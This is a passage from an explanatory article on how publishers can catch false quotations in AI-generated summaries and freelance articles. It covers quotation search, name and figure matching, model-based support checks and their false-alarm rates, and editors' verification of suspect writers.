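> Northfield council voted 7-5 on Tuesday to delay closing Mill Lane library until March. Ann Reid, who chairs the finance committee, said the delay would cost £40,000. Tom Reid, who leads the campaign to save the library, called the vote "a stay of execution".

And suppose that a model summarises it like this:

> Northfield council has voted 7-5 to save Mill Lane library. Campaigner Tom Reid called the vote "a temporary reprieve". He said the delay would cost £40,000.

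All three sentences are wrong. The program starts with the simplest check, searching the article for the exact words that the summary puts in quotation marks. It first makes the punctuation and spacing consistent in both texts. "A temporary reprieve" isn't in the article, so the program holds the summary back.

It then lists the names and figures, puts them into a standard form so that "£40,000" matches "40,000 pounds", and looks for each one in the article. Northfield, Mill Lane, Tom Reid, 7-5 and £40,000 all appear, so this check finds nothing wrong.

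The last check is about meaning. The program splits the summary into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, so that "He said" becomes "Tom Reid said". It pairs each sentence with passages from the article, and a language model estimates the probability that the passage supports the sentence. The sentence keeps its best score:

support for a sentence = highest P(passage supports sentence) among all passages

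If any sentence scores below a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the program holds the summary and shows an editor the sentence beside the closest passage. Short passages can cause false alarms, because a true sentence may combine facts from two paragraphs. Longer passages avoid this, but make the model more likely to miss a detail.

| Sentence in the summary | Exact quotation | Names and figures | Meaning |
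|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to save the library | None to check | Match | Should fail, because the vote only delays the closure |
| Tom Reid called the vote "a temporary reprieve" | Fails | Match | May pass, because the meaning is close |
| Tom Reid said the delay would cost £40,000 | None to check | Match | Should fail, because Ann Reid said it |

The false quotations at Ars Technica and The New York Times were paraphrases in quotation marks. A model that judges meaning might have passed them both. A plain text search would have rejected them because it matches only exact wording, and newspapers could have run one decades before language models existed.

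But the search has to use the original source. At the Times, the AI tool had returned a summary that looked like a transcript, and the false words would have matched it. For a speech on video, the program needs a transcript of the speech. If the transcription software gets a word wrong, the program will reject a genuine quotation, which takes an editor some time to sort out but doesn't mislead readers.

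The search can also miss a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong person. Staff found both misattributed and invented quotations in the Post's podcasts. Because the scripts came from the paper's own articles, a program could have searched those articles and flagged an invented quotation. It would have needed the check on meaning to catch a misattributed one, or a source's opinion presented as the paper's.

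### How many false alarms?

Models that check whether a source supports a statement also make mistakes. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested models on statements that people had already compared with source documents. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, had a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a model passes and the share of unsupported ones that it flags. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did about as well at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

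Newer models probably do better, but even a good checker produces many false alarms when errors are rare. In the browser study by Xia and colleagues, 2.5 per cent of the sentences contradicted the article, or 25 in every 1,000. A checker that is right 75 per cent of the time about both good and bad sentences would flag 19 of those 25 errors and 244 of the 975 other sentences, so only about one flag in fourteen would be a real error. At 95 per cent, it would flag 24 errors and 49 other sentences, so about one flag in three would be real.

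Editors who see thirteen false alarms for every real error may start dismissing the alarms without looking. A publisher can reduce the number of alarms by loosening the threshold, but then it will publish more errors. A strict threshold would make sense for a story about a criminal trial, and a looser one for a school soccer report.

Publishers also have to decide what to do with sentences that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Xia and colleagues' checker put 14.7 per cent of sentences in this group, often because the browser had added background. If a publisher held back every summary with at least one unsupported or contradicted sentence, and such sentences were distributed at random, it would hold back about 85 per cent of ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.828^10). It would be better to instruct the model not to add background, and then hold back any summary that still contains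 it.

A checking model may also share the writing model's mistakes. Zahraei and colleagues found that models are less faithful to a document when it contradicts what they generally treat as true. If one model changes a surprising finding into a familiar one, a second model with similar training may be more likely to accept the familiar version. A publisher can reduce this risk by using a checker from another company, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

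Adding a second model, like adding a second editor, doesn't prove that the check works. The Post had a second model, and its staff still heard invented quotations. The publisher has to test the checking model the same way it tests its editors, by planting errors of each kind and measuring how many it catches.

### The editors who questioned their writers

The best-documented successful checks involve articles by freelancers who appear to have used AI to invent people and interviews. Tobitt describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, accepted a pitch about private medical memberships in 2025 from a writer called Victoria Goldiee, then began to doubt that she was in Toronto. She said she had written for publications in several countries and claimed to have done multiple interviews before he commissioned the article.

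Hune-Brown couldn't find her work at the Canadian publications she had named. A doctor she said she had interviewed told him they had never spoken. People she had quoted in earlier articles elsewhere also denied talking to her. The Local never ran the piece, and after its investigation four other publications removed articles by her.

Those publications allow a rough comparison because they dealt with the same writer. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland published quotations that its editor later believed were fabricated, and a call to one of the people quoted might have stopped the article. But the Guardian's piece was a first-person essay about sharing music. Such an essay may quote nobody, so an editor would have to check it another way.

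At The Grind, another Toronto magazine, the editors became suspicious in June 2025 when they learned that the writer of an article about two local restaurants was based outside Canada. The article included direct quotations and descriptions of the interiors. When challenged, the writer said the characters and places were "fictional composites". The editors scrapped the article, checked the issue's other commissions and strongly suspected AI in seven more. When asked about their sources, some of those writers gave fake phone numbers, fake addresses and broken links.

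Wired acknowledged that its article by the invented freelancer Margaux Blanchard had not gone through a proper fact-check or a senior editor's read, although first-time contributors should generally get both. After the Mississippi Free Press published a column by a false author, its opinion editor noticed similar signs in three other columns and pulled them before publication.

Not all of this carries over to AI summaries. The Grind's editors looked for vague prose, American spelling and drafts that didn't match their headlines. Such signs can suggest that a machine wrote an article, but a publisher that generated the text already knows that, and the signs don't show which sentences are false. Checking a writer's identity doesn't help either if the writer is a trusted reporter using the company's own tool. The Toronto editors investigated because something about the writers seemed odd. Nothing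 will seem odd about a bureau chief's article, so editors have to check it as a matter of routine.

Contacting the person quoted can still catch made-up quotes. Scott Shambaugh could have told Ars Technica at once that he hadn't written those sentences, and the Aalborg researcher could have told Berlingske that they had never spoken. But the check is slow. Four calls might take half an hour if everybody answers, which is reasonable for an investigation but impractical for a daily roundup with forty items. It would mostly be wasted effort for McClatchy's rewritten stories, because the reporters had already done the interviews.

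Calling is also the wrong way to check words spoken in public. A politician's office may take a day to reply, and the politician may want to disown a sentence that is on the recording.

The Grind's other method, asking writers to show where their material came from, takes less work and suits AI text well. An editor can require a link for every quotation from a document and a timestamp for every quotation from a recorded speech. A reporter who has heard the words can usually supply the timestamp in a minute or so. To meet this requirement for the false Poilievre quotation, the Times's bureau chief would have had to look for the words in the video, and they were not there.
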